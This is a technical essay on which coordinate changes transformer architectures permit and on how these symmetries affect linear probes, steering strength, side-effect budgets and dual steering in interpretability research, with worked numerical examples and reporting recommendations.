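If the gains stay in the normalization layers, the transformer permits fewer coordinate changes. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) shows that a rotation Q must then keep every layer's gain matrix diagonal. Unless two coordinates have equal gains at every normalization layer, only signed permutations, which reorder coordinates and flip some of their signs, do this. Sweeney checked the stored gains of five public models and found no such pair.

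LayerNorm, which GPT-2 and other older models use, first subtracts the mean of an activation's coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this removes the part of h along the all-ones vector **1**, so a general rotation no longer commutes with the normalization. Sweeney flipped the signs of random coordinates in GPT-2 and adjusted the weights to match, and the logits changed by as much as 106. Permitted relabelings in seven other transformers changed the logits by at most 0.00013. Ashkboos and colleagues restore the full set of rotations by moving the subtraction into the embeddings and output matrices, after which LayerNorm acts as RMSNorm.

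LayerNorm also permits a change that RMSNorm does not. It removes the component along **1** before each layer reads the activation, so that component can take any value without affecting the output. For almost any vector a, the map A = I + **1**a^T adds a multiple of **1** that depends on the activation h, and the layers' input weights can stay the same. The original and transformed networks compute the same function, but their activations can have quite different Euclidean lengths and cosines. A researcher can remove this difference by subtracting from each activation the mean of its own coordinates, which is not the same as subtracting the average activation.

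### After the gains

Some researchers train probes on a layer's normalized input instead of the residual stream. Each coordinate of that input can be rescaled separately, because multiplying its gain by s and dividing the matching column of W by s leaves the layer's output unchanged. With gains of (1, 4), the map from n(h) to the layer's input is A = diag(1, 4), as in the two-dimensional example.

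Folding the gains into W therefore changes an L2-penalized probe on the normalized input, although it doesn't change the network's function. It doesn't affect a probe on the residual stream. The objection therefore supports a Euclidean penalty before the gains are applied, but not after.

### Queries and keys

Attention lets each token collect information from earlier ones. In each attention head, a token's normalized activation x gives a query q = W_Q x and a key k = W_K x, and the product of one token's query with another's key determines how much attention the first pays to the second. For any invertible matrix Λ, replacing W_Q with ΛW_Q and W_K with Λ^{-T}W_K keeps every product:

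(Λq)·(Λ^{-T}k) = q·k.

A key transforms as a linear functional on queries, so the dot product of a query and a key needs no metric. Taking the dot product of two keys requires a metric that the architecture doesn't define.

Most current models use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which restrict Λ. RoPE divides the coordinates of a head into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. The product becomes q·R(τ)k, where τ is the distance between the tokens and R(τ) contains the rotations. If Λ multiplies the queries and Λ' the keys, then

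Λ^T R(τ)Λ' = R(τ) for every τ.

Setting τ = 0 gives Λ' = Λ^{-T}, as before. Substituting this back gives R(τ)Λ' = Λ'R(τ), so Λ' must commute with all the rotations. When the coordinate pairs rotate at different rates, the only such matrices rotate and scale each pair separately. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) prove in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that, for almost all attention layers with RoPE, the only other freedom is in the order of the heads and in the value vectors.

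In many models, several query heads also share one key head, and those query heads must then use the same Λ. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) counts the free parameters that remain when a layer has both RoPE and shared key heads. A layer with 32 query heads of 128 dimensions and 8 key heads, as in Llama-3.1-8B, has 1,024, compared with 524,288 if the heads were separate and did not use RoPE.

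Even these restricted coordinate changes can alter cosines a great deal. In a head with four coordinates, for example, the keys (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, −1, 0) are perpendicular. Multiplying the first pair of coordinates in every key by 3 and dividing the first pair in every query by 3 preserves all attention scores but raises the cosine between these two keys from 0 to 0.8.

Yao and colleagues apply this to KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity. Two networks that compute the same function could discard different tokens. They suggest measuring the distance between keys by

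d(k₁, k₂)² = (k₁ − k₂)·Ω(k₁ − k₂),

where Ω is the average of qq^T over actual queries. This is the average squared change in the attention score when one key replaces the other. It is the same in both networks, since Ω changes in the opposite way to the keys. They don't dispute that KeyDiff works, only that cosines between keys explain why it does.

### Values and head outputs

Each token also has a value vector W_V x. A head averages these vectors using its attention weights, and the average z is the head output. The layer then multiplies z by an output matrix W_O and adds the result to the residual stream. For any invertible Γ, the changes W_V → ΓW_V and W_O → W_OΓ^{-1} turn z into Γz, while the contribution to the stream stays the same:

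W_OΓ^{-1}Γz = W_O z.

*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel et al., 2024) gives this as its example of a known redundancy in transformers, because only the product W_O W_V affects the output. RoPE doesn't restrict Γ because it rotates only queries and keys. *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (2026) shows that the rewriting still works when several query heads share a value head, if the same Γ adjusts all their output matrices. Rounding can cause small differences when weights are stored at limited precision.

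An L2 probe on head outputs can therefore differ between two networks that compute the same function. If a head's outputs have the class means and covariance of the two-dimensional example, the ridge probe at λ = 1 classifies 81.4% of examples correctly. Rewriting the network with Γ = diag(1, 4) and running the same code on the same texts raises the accuracy to 86.8% and turns the probe's direction by 19.5 degrees, measured in the original coordinates. A researcher who ranks heads by the accuracy of penalized probes could choose different heads in the two networks. Li and colleagues' inference-time intervention acts on head outputs, so its unit of steering strength also depends on Γ.

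Many developers train with weight decay, which may reduce this freedom by pulling the network's weights towards zero. Among pairs of matrices with the same product, the sum of squared weights is smallest when W_V W_V^T = W_O^T W_O, and this condition fixes Γ up to a rotation. To the extent that weight decay enforces this condition, angles between head outputs have a fixed meaning that comes from another L2 penalty.

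Training the probe on W_O z, the head's contribution to the residual stream, avoids the dependence on Γ because this vector is the same in both networks. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) concludes more generally that a measurement from just one of a head's projection matrices describes the network's parameterization rather than the head.

### The final representation

To predict the next token, the model takes the final representation f, multiplies it by an unembedding vector u_z for each token z, and applies the softmax function to the resulting logits. Suppose we replace f with Af and every u_z with A^{-T}(u_z + c), where c is any fixed vector. The new logit is

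A^{-T}(u_z + c)·Af = u_z·f + c·f.

The term c·f is the same for all tokens, so it cancels in the softmax. The last step of the model, considered alone, therefore permits every invertible map. Park, Choe and Veitch use this freedom to argue that training does not single out an inner product.

In a real transformer, though, f is the output of a normalization layer. Before the gains are applied, every f from an RMSNorm lies on a sphere of radius √d, which a general A would turn into an ellipsoid. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), which describes an attack that recovers a model's unembedding matrix up to a linear map, shows that a transformer without normalization permits any invertible map of the stream, while one with RMSNorm permits only rotations. After the gains are applied, each coordinate can again have its own scale. In those coordinates, the inner product that gives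 all final representations the same length is diag(1/γ²), where each entry is the reciprocal of a squared gain. It equals the Euclidean one only if the gains are equal.

The shift c is still possible with normalization. It changes the cosines between unembedding vectors but not the differences between them. For instance, adding (1, 1) to the perpendicular vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives (2, 1) and (1, 2), whose cosine is 0.8. In models that use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, the shift would also change the model's input, so it is not generally available in those models.

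### Which measurements describe the model

Yao and colleagues sort common measurements by the largest group of maps that preserves them.

| Maps | Quantities they preserve |
|---|---|
| All invertible linear maps and shifts | Rank and span of centered activations, intersections of subspaces, canonical correlations |
| Rotations, reflections, uniform rescaling and shifts | Cosines between directions, leading principal components, effective rank, centered kernel alignment, nearest neighbours |
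| Rotations, reflections and shifts | Lengths, distances, size of an intervention, reconstruction loss of a sparse autoencoder |

They propose that a claim about a model should remain true under at least the maps its architecture permits. Otherwise the claim could be true of one network and false of another that computes the same function. By this standard, cosines in an RMSNorm model's residual stream are acceptable, but lengths are not, because uniform rescaling changes them. For head outputs, only the first row of the table meets the standard.

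Sparse autoencoders can depend on a norm through their training loss. If we apply an invertible map to the activations, we can adjust the encoder and decoder so that every feature keeps its value. But the Euclidean reconstruction error changes unless the map is a rotation or reflection, so training on the new activations may favour different features.

One could still defend the Euclidean norm on the grounds that training produces one particular set of weights, whose geometry is a fact about the model a researcher has. Yao and colleagues accept this, but answer that the fact concerns those weights and the procedure that produced them, so anyone who wants to generalize has to show that it is stable across random seeds and training runs.

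The evidence on stability is mixed. Kornblith and colleagues found similar distances between examples in image classifiers trained from different seeds. They also explain that if the initial weights come from a distribution with no preferred direction, gradient descent on rotated activations produces the same distribution of training runs, while a general linear map would change it. This argument is weaker for language models because developers usually train them with variants of Adam, and Sweeney shows that only signed permutations preserve Adam's averages of squared gradients.

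Sweeney also compared two separately trained language models, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. On held-out text, the best orthogonal map between their activations explained 15% of the variance, while ridge regression explained 47%. If the models differed only by a rotation, the orthogonal map would have done about as well as the regression. But the models belong to different generations, and two models trained with the same recipe might match more closely. Models fine-tuned from the same base keep almost all of its coordinates; 96% to 100% of them matched in Sweeney's tests. Researchers can therefore reuse directions across such models, but this result doesn't show whether a new base model would have the same geometry.

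### What rotation symmetry leaves open

Suppose the objection is entirely right about the residual stream, so that only rotations and reflections matter. An L2-penalized probe then gives the same predictions in every version of the network. However, so does a probe penalized by w·Σw, where Σ is the within-class covariance. Under a rotation, Σ becomes QΣQ^T and w becomes Qw, so

(Qw)·(QΣQ^T)(Qw) = w·Σw.

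In the two-dimensional example with λ = 1, the two penalties give probes 19.5 degrees apart. If we rotate the network's activations, both probes rotate with them and the angle between the probes stays the same, so we can't use rotation symmetry to choose between the penalties.

Rotational symmetry singles out the Euclidean norm if researchers must use the same matrix M in every rotated version of the network, without looking at its data or weights. M must then satisfy QMQ^T = M for every rotation Q, and only multiples of the identity do. This is a good reason to choose the Euclidean norm when there is too little data to estimate another metric, but it is no reason to prefer it to a metric from a well-estimated covariance.

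The defence gets weaker as fewer maps are permitted, because a smaller group of maps preserves more norms. If the gains are left in place, only signed permutations remain. These preserve the L1 and L∞ norms as well as the Euclidean norm, so a researcher could defend any of the three by the same argument. If an architecture forbids a coordinate change, the change isn't needed to describe the same model in another way, but this doesn't show that the current coordinates have the right metric.

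A stronger architectural argument for using Euclidean length is that RMSNorm divides each activation by it, up to a constant factor. When steering lengthens the activation, this division shrinks the original activation's contribution. If the steering vector is perpendicular to the activation and equally long, the original activation reaches the next layer at 71% of its former size. If the vector is a tenth as long, the figure is 99.5%. The steering vector's Euclidean length relative to the activation's therefore determines the size of this side effect, which is negligible for small displacements.

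For small displacements, the response of the later layers matters more, and their gains differ. If a layer has gains γ, a small displacement v perpendicular to the activation reaches its weights as a multiple of diag(γ)v. At a layer with gains (1, 1), the displacement (2, 0) arrives twice as long as (0, 1). At a layer with gains (1, 4), they arrive as multiples of (2, 0) and (0, 4), so the second is twice as long. Both layers read the same residual stream, but no single inner product on it gives the lengths at both. Sweeney's check of public models tested only whether gains are exactly equal, so the differences in practice could be small. The weight matrices that follow also amplify some directions more than others, so displacements of equal Euclidean length can have unequal effects even when all the gains are the same.

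## Penalties and budgets that do not depend on coordinates

Rotational symmetry does not determine the inner product, but a researcher can avoid choosing one by using quantities that are the same in all coordinates, such as a probe's scores or the model's predictions. The researcher must still make other choices, most often which text to measure these quantities on.

| Method | Choice it removes | Choice it leaves |
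|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the variance of the scores | Feature scale and axes | Text and estimator for the covariance, λ |
| Jeffreys-prior penalty | Feature scale and axes, penalty strength | Labelled examples, which must outnumber the dimensions |
| Penalty on each logit | Feature scale and axes, if training converges | Form and strength of the penalty |
| Variance-based robust objective | Feature scale and axes, if the classes overlap | Loss, amount of reweighting |
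| Causal inner product | Feature scale and axes | Weight of each token in the vocabulary |
| Steering strength set by a probe's score | Unit of length | Probe |
| Steering strength set by side effects | Unit of length | Reference text, output measure, size of the budget |
| Curves of effect against side effect | Unit of length, size of the budget | Reference text, output measures |
| Dual steering | Metric that converts a probe into a displacement | Probe, amount of regularization |

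### Penalizing the variance of the scores

The variance of a probe's scores within a class is w·Σw. If λw·Σw replaces the L2 penalty, a coordinate change h' = Ah leaves the penalty as it was:

w'·Σ'w' = w·A^{-1}(AΣA^T)A^{-T}w = w·Σw.

In the two-dimensional example, the discriminant probe is (0.5, 4) before the rescaling and (0.5, 1) after it, and its scores have a within-class variance of 5 in both cases. The logistic loss is also unchanged, so the penalized fit is equivariant. If Σ is invertible, the fit has a unique finite minimizer even on separable data.

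For ridge regression, this penalty works like whitening, so λ shortens the probe without changing its direction. In logistic regression on separable data, λ can still change the direction. As λ tends to zero, the direction approaches the one with the largest margin relative to √(w·Σw), and as λ grows, it approaches Σ^{-1}Δμ.

The Bayesian form of this penalty is Zellner's g-prior, a Gaussian prior on w with mean zero and covariance (g/n)Σ_T^{-1}, where Σ_T is the covariance of all activations. If the penalty uses Σ_T instead of Σ, minimizing the average logistic loss plus the penalty gives the most probable w given the data for g = 1/(2λ). The common choice g = n makes the prior covariance Σ_T^{-1}, which doesn't shrink as the dataset grows.

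### The Jeffreys-prior penalty

In 1993, the statistician David Firth proposed a penalty without a strength to tune. It adds a term to the log-likelihood ℓ, so that training maximizes

ℓ(w, b) + ½ log det(X^T W X).

Each row of X is an activation h_i preceded by a 1 for the intercept. W is a diagonal matrix with entries p_i(1 − p_i), where p_i is the probability the probe assigns to the positive label. A coordinate change leaves these probabilities unchanged and multiplies the determinant by det(A)². This adds the constant log|det A| to the objective, which does not change which probe is best.

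On separable data, large weights push every p_i towards 0 or 1. The determinant then tends to zero and its logarithm to minus infinity, so the best weights stay finite. For example, with one positive example at h = 1 and one negative example at h = −1, the weight would grow without limit if there were no penalty. The best probe under the penalty has b = 0 and w = log 3 = 1.10, and gives each correct label a probability of 75%. If the examples are at 10 and −10 instead, the weight is 0.11 and the probabilities are the same.

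Kosmidis and Zietkiewicz (2024), in *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression*, cite a proof that the penalized estimate is always finite if the feature matrix X has full rank. They simulated 100 settings with 2,000 examples each and up to 0.6 features per example. An unpenalized estimate should exist in only 22 of them. In those settings the penalized weights were on average 1.02 times their true size, so the penalty nearly removes the overestimate that Zhao and colleagues describe for unpenalized fits.

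In the other settings, the penalty usually made the weights too small. Kosmidis and Zietkiewicz fit a formula for the shrinkage and conjecture that it holds generally. For 1,000 features, 2,000 examples, balanced labels and true log-odds with a standard deviation of 5, the formula gives weights about 41% of their true size. Dividing the weights by 0.41 corrects the size of the log-odds but doesn't change the weights' direction.

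Computation time may be less of an obstacle than earlier work suggested. Sur and Candès reported a run time of about 2.5 hours for 400 features and 2,000 examples, but Kosmidis and Zietkiewicz needed less than two minutes on average with up to 1,100 features.

### Penalties on individual logits

Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*, study a penalty on each example's score, or logit, z = w·h. The loss for one example is

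(1 − α) log(1 + e^{−yz}) + αf(z),

where f is convex and even, for instance z², and α sets the strength of the penalty. Label smoothing is a penalty of this kind. It replaces the labels 1 and 0 with values such as 0.95 and 0.05, so an example's loss is smallest when the probe assigns its correct label a probability of 95%, which is a logit of 2.94 in the right direction. Without the penalty, a larger correct logit is always better. With it, training pulls all the correct logits towards a common target z*.

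Beck and colleagues prove that this leads to the discriminant direction if the data are Gaussian. After they flip the signs of negative examples, the logits are Gaussian, with a mean and standard deviation proportional to the length of w. For a given mean, a smaller standard deviation always lowers the expected loss. The best direction therefore has the smallest ratio of standard deviation to mean, which defines Fisher's discriminant.

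The result also holds for other data if the loss is exactly quadratic around z* and there are more examples than dimensions. In that case the method is least squares with labels z* and −z*. For most losses the result is only approximate, and the approximation improves as the logits cluster more tightly.

In simulations with heavy-tailed noise, the direction of w changed abruptly when α went from zero to a small positive value. As α increased further, the direction changed little, but the length of w kept changing. An L2 penalty, by contrast, can change the probe's direction continuously as λ grows.

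Beck and colleagues also find that the penalty can reduce the amount of data a probe needs. If the activations have no noise along the direction that separates the classes, a probe with any positive α classifies new examples perfectly once there are more examples than dimensions. Without the penalty, it needs twice as many, which for d = 4096 means 8,192 examples instead of 4,096. The penalized probe needs fewer because weights along the separating direction alone give every example its ideal logit, and no other weights do so if the examples span the space. Real activations have noise along this direction, so the reduction would usually be smaller.

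Between these two thresholds, a weak penalty takes effect slowly. The probe first fits the training set and performs poorly on new examples, and only later turns towards the better direction. The delay grows without limit as α approaches zero. If training stops early, the probe may still depend on the coordinates.

To test this dependence, Beck and colleagues took activations from the last hidden layer of ResNet-18, an image classifier, and trained only a linear classifier on them. They then rescaled the part of each activation orthogonal to the subspace spanned by the class means. The unpenalized classifier's accuracy fell substantially, while the classifier with a logit penalty was more robust.

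In theory, the penalized classifier's accuracy should not change, because the fit is equivariant. But equivariance does not guarantee higher accuracy. In Beck and colleagues' simulations, the unpenalized probe did better at some noise levels, probably because the Euclidean margin puts little weight on low-variance directions, which helps when those directions contain only noise.

### Penalizing the variance of the losses

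Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, penalize the variance of the losses instead of the scores. For each candidate probe, they reweight the training examples within a fixed limit ρ so as to make the average loss as large as possible, and then choose the probe for which this worst case is smallest. When the losses vary enough, the worst case equals

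mean loss + √(2ρ Var(loss)/n).

Suppose 900 examples have a loss of 0.1, 100 have a loss of 2, and ρ = 10. The worst reweighting gives each high-loss example a weight of 1.42 and each low-loss example a weight of 0.95, which raises the average loss from 0.29 to 0.37. Duchi and Namkoong report that the method improves accuracy on rare classes with little drop in accuracy on common ones.

The objective contains only losses, so it is the same in all coordinates. On separable data it still has no finite minimizer, because the mean and variance of the losses can fall to zero together. The optimizer's norm therefore determines the direction again.

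### Covariance from unlabelled text

All four methods have the same limitation when there are fewer labelled examples than dimensions. The covariance Σ is then singular, so w·Σw does not penalize some directions. The determinant in the Jeffreys penalty is zero for every probe, and many different probes give the same logits and losses. The impossibility argument for small training sets implies that no adjustment to these penalties can determine an equivariant probe from the labelled data alone.

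The usual remedy is to shrink Σ towards a multiple of the identity, as Sadeghi and Becker do, but this brings back the Euclidean metric. Shrinking Σ towards its own diagonal instead still makes the result depend on the choice of axes, as standardization does.

Unlabelled activations offer another solution. If Σ_ref is their covariance, a ridge probe with the penalty λw·Σ_ref w has the direction

w_λ = (Σ + λΣ_ref)^{-1}Δμ.

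Both covariances transform the same way, so the probe is equivariant. The penalty strength λ also has no units, so λ = 1 gives the labelled and reference covariances equal weight even if someone multiplies all activations by 1,000.

But the direction now depends on the reference text. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the second feature hardly varies in short answers, but in web pages it varies as much as the first.

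| Reference text | Σ_ref | Angle of the probe at λ = 1 | Angle as λ grows without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | diag(4, 0.25) | 82.9° | 82.9° |
| Web pages | diag(4, 4) | 43.3° | 26.6° |

The choice of text can therefore change the probe's direction as much as the choice of coordinates can. The advantage of choosing text is that another researcher can reproduce the result by using the same text with any version of the network. The probe's intended use can also guide the choice, since a researcher who plans to monitor chat messages has a reason to estimate Σ_ref from them.

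The reference sample must contain more activations than dimensions, and preferably many more, since small variances are hard to estimate. The choice of tokens also matters. Aparin and Gaintseva found that a prompt's first token can have an unusual norm, so including first tokens could noticeably change Σ_ref.

### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch's causal inner product takes its covariance from the model's vocabulary. Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, give the usual formula for two unembedding vectors u and u' as

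u·Σ_U^{-1}u',

where Σ_U is the covariance of the unembedding vectors over all tokens. Unembedding vectors are functionals on the final representation, so the corresponding metric for displacements is M = Σ_U. The squared length v·Σ_U v is the variance, over the vocabulary, of the changes in logits that v causes. This is the same in all coordinates. Current vocabularies contain far more tokens than the representation has dimensions, so Σ_U is normally invertible. However, the formula gives a rare token as much weight as a common one.

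Park, Choe and Veitch support this inner product with evidence that unrelated concepts are nearly orthogonal under it. Golechha and colleagues object in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that such results are "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces". They found the same geometry in random, untrained unembedding vectors after whitening them. Random directions in thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so we should expect near-zero cosines even if the vectors had no meaning. This objection removes much of the evidence for preferring the inner product but doesn't affect its definition.

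Marinov and colleagues concede the point about whitening and focus on exceptions to orthogonality. They studied 28 contrasts between languages, such as English and French, in three models. Most pairs of contrasts with no language in common were nearly orthogonal, and the exceptions tended to match known similarities between languages. The exceptions are more informative than the near-zero values. However, related languages also share spellings, and therefore tokens, which could produce some of the overlap.

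In *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) build an inner product from the directions into which a model's activations decompose. Its metric is (DD^T)^{-1}, where D is the matrix with these directions as columns. They report that under this metric the angles between representations are again centred on 90 degrees, and take this as evidence that it captures the underlying geometry. But the metric whitens the columns of D, so Golechha and colleagues' objection applies to it too.

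A bound on vectors' lengths can also force their directions to be nearly orthogonal. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that a feature's probe can be almost perpendicular to the vector that represents the feature, and that different features can have almost parallel vectors. But if all the probes and feature vectors have length close to 1, each probe must nearly align with its own feature's vector, and the vectors of different features must be nearly orthogonal.

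The alignment follows from the fact that, when w·v = 1, the cosine between w and v is 1 divided by the product of their lengths. For the discriminant probe and the mean difference in the two-dimensional example, scaled so that w·v = 1, this product is 1.80 in the original coordinates and exactly 1 after the rescaling, so they satisfy the bound in only one of the two coordinate systems.

### Setting steering strength by its effects

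To set steering strength without a norm, a researcher can choose α so that the displacement αv raises a stated probe's score by c:

α = c/(w·v).

The steering strength needed to raise the score by a given amount depends on the probe. With the discriminant probe (0.5, 4), raising the score by 5 requires 10 units of the steering vector (1, 0) or 1.25 units of (0, 1). With the Euclidean ridge probe (0.4, 0.8), it requires 12.5 or 6.25 units, so the ratio between the two strengths falls from 8 to 2. This method therefore removes the dependence on coordinates only if the probe comes from an equivariant fit or is published with its weights. Raising the score by a fixed amount also doesn't guarantee a fixed change in the model's behaviour.

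A side-effect budget uses the model's predictions instead. Sadeghi and Becker measure

K = average over neutral texts x of KL(p₀(·|x) || p_T(·|x)),

where p₀ and p_T are the next-token probabilities without and with steering. For small strengths,

K ≈ ½α² v·Fv, with F = average of J^T C J.

Here J is the matrix of derivatives of the final representation with respect to the steered activation, and C is the covariance of the unembedding vectors under the model's predicted probabilities. If F is invertible, it defines an inner product that transforms correctly under a change of coordinates. A KL budget therefore replaces Euclidean length with a length that the model and the neutral text determine.

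The choice of text used to compute F can reverse the ranking of two steering vectors. Suppose (1, 0) and (0, 1) raise a target logit by the same amount per unit, and F is diag(1, 4) on encyclopedia articles but diag(4, 1) on computer code. If the vectors are scaled to have equal side effects on the articles, (1, 0) raises the logit twice as much as (0, 1), but if they are scaled to have equal side effects on the code, it raises the logit half as much. The budget also allows very large steps in any direction that hardly affects the neutral text, even if those steps disrupt other text. The neutral text should therefore include samples similar to the text that users want the intervention to leave alone.

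Budgets can also catch steering that is too strong. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) treats an intervention as too disruptive if the KL divergence reaches 12. It then fits a line to the divergence at different strengths, estimates where the line reaches 12 and tries again at 80% of that strength. The line fit well in eight of ten cases (R² above 0.93), but each fit used only three strengths. In one case, the fitted line gave 13.69 at zero strength, where the true divergence is zero, so that line can't describe weak steering.

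A researcher can avoid choosing a single budget by plotting the target effect against the side effect over a range of strengths α. Changing the unit of α relabels the points on the curve without moving it. If the curves for two steering vectors cross, the better vector depends on how much side effect is acceptable, and a comparison at one budget would not show this. The curves still depend on the reference text and on how the researcher measures both effects.

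### Dual steering

Park and colleagues use the same idea to choose the steering direction itself. They work at the model's last step, where the logit of token z is u_z·f for the final representation f. Instead of adding a probe w to f, which would mix a functional with a displacement, they add it to the average unembedding vector under the model's predictions:

φ(f) = ∑_z p(z)u_z, and φ(f_t) = φ(f₀) + tw.

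The vector φ(f) is an average of functionals, so adding w to it is valid in all coordinates. For softmax predictions, φ(f) also determines all the probabilities. To add a small w to φ(f), f must move by C^{-1}w, where C is the covariance of the unembedding vectors under the current predictions. Dual steering therefore uses C as its metric and updates it after every step. The causal inner product has a similar form, but it gives all tokens equal weight and doesn't change with the prompt.

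They prove that if a final representation minimizes KL(P₀ || P), the divergence from the original predictions, among all those with a fixed probe score c, then dual steering reaches it. The proof uses the gradient of this divergence with respect to f, which is φ(f) − φ(f₀). At the minimum, the gradient must be perpendicular to every displacement that keeps the score fixed, so it is a multiple of w.

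Park and colleagues also prove that this solution changes unrelated content as little as possible, under two further assumptions:

- The probe gives the exact probability of the concept for every final representation, so all representations with the same score have the same concept probability.
- The predictions factorize. The vocabulary consists of pairs such as "father" and "mother", which differ only in the concept, and neutral tokens such as "friend". The concept's probability is the same within every pair and independent of which pair or neutral token the model chooses.

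The total divergence then splits into a part for the concept and a part for everything else. Fixing the score fixes the concept part, so minimizing the total minimizes the other part.

A three-token example shows the difference. Let the unembedding vectors be (0, 0) for "father", (1, 0) for "mother" and (1, 1) for "friend", and let w = (1, 0), so the score is the log-odds of "mother" against "father". Each method below changes these odds from 1:3 to 3:1. The third column uses different coordinates, in which the vector for "friend" is (0, 1) and the other two are unchanged.

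| | Before steering | Adding w | Adding w in other coordinates | Dual steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "father" | 60% | 14.3% | 23.1% | 20% |
| "mother" | 20% | 42.9% | 69.2% | 60% |
| "friend" | 20% | 42.9% | 7.7% | 20% |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.44 |

Adding w more than doubles the probability of "friend" in one coordinate system and cuts it by more than half in the other. Dual steering leaves it at 20% in both.

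Real predictions often concentrate on a few tokens, which makes C nearly singular. Park and colleagues therefore solve (C + αI)v = w with α = 0.005 and take many small steps along v. The added identity matrix restores the Euclidean metric in directions where C is much smaller than α, so the method is only approximately independent of coordinates. It depends on them most when the model is very confident.

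They tested the method on the language model Gemma-3-4B and on MetaCLIP-2, which matches images with captions. For the language model, they drew contexts from 10,000 web texts and steered concepts such as changing verbs to their third-person form or English words to French. They used more than 300 pairs of tokens, and kept only contexts where the three most likely tokens were all on the same side of a concept and had a combined probability of at least 70%. To reduce computation, they computed C from the 20,000 most likely tokens out of about 262,000. Each run stopped when the concept's probability within the pairs reached 99.99%.

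Park and colleagues plot the results against the concept's probability. Both methods reached the target concept, but dual steering better preserved the total probability of the pairs, the distribution over unrelated content and the ranking of that content. This advantage is partly built in, because dual steering minimizes a divergence close to the one used to measure success.

The gap was smaller when the steering vector was the mean difference of the final representations. Adding this vector to f often preserved the total probability of the pairs and nearly minimized the off-target divergence, which makes sense because a mean difference is a displacement. It could still change the ranking, however. Dual steering has the opposite mismatch here because it adds the mean difference to φ. It still does better, so its advantage can't come from always adding the right type of vector.

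The assumption about the probe also failed in practice. At a given score, dual steering usually produced a lower concept probability than natural contexts did. The method still preserved unrelated content better, but the theorem doesn't explain that result because its assumptions didn't hold.

Researchers usually steer at earlier layers, but Park and colleagues leave those layers to future work. In principle, the matrix J^T C J gives the metric at any layer, and averaging it over reference texts gives F. For small displacements, moving along F^{-1}w raises a probe's score by a given amount with approximately the smallest side effect on those texts.

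### What a paper should report

To let others reproduce a direction and its strength, a paper should report these settings:

- The model version, layer and token positions, and whether the activations come from before or after the normalization gains.
- The number of examples in each class, the number of dimensions and whether the training data are linearly separable.
- Every preprocessing step, the data used to compute it and the coordinates of the published weights.
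- The full training loss, including whether it is a sum or an average, whether it penalizes the intercept, and the penalty strength relative to the activations' variance.
- The optimizer, starting point, step size and stopping rule, which can determine the direction when training stops early or the loss has no finite minimizer.
- The text, number of activations and shrinkage behind any covariance estimate.
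- The formula for the intervention, the steering vector's length before normalization and the typical length of the activations.
- The side effects on a named text, the direction of the KL divergence, and the target effect over a range of strengths.

Authors can make reuse easier by publishing Δμ and Σ along with the final direction. For d = 4096, Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries, or 34 megabytes at 32-bit precision. From Δμ and Σ, a reader can compute the mean difference, the discriminant and any ridge probe between them under any inner product.

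Researchers can also test whether a probe depends on its coordinates by multiplying each feature by a random factor between ½ and 2, refitting the probe with the same code, and comparing the two probes' scores on held-out examples. If the scores differ noticeably, the paper should state which inner product the fit used and why.
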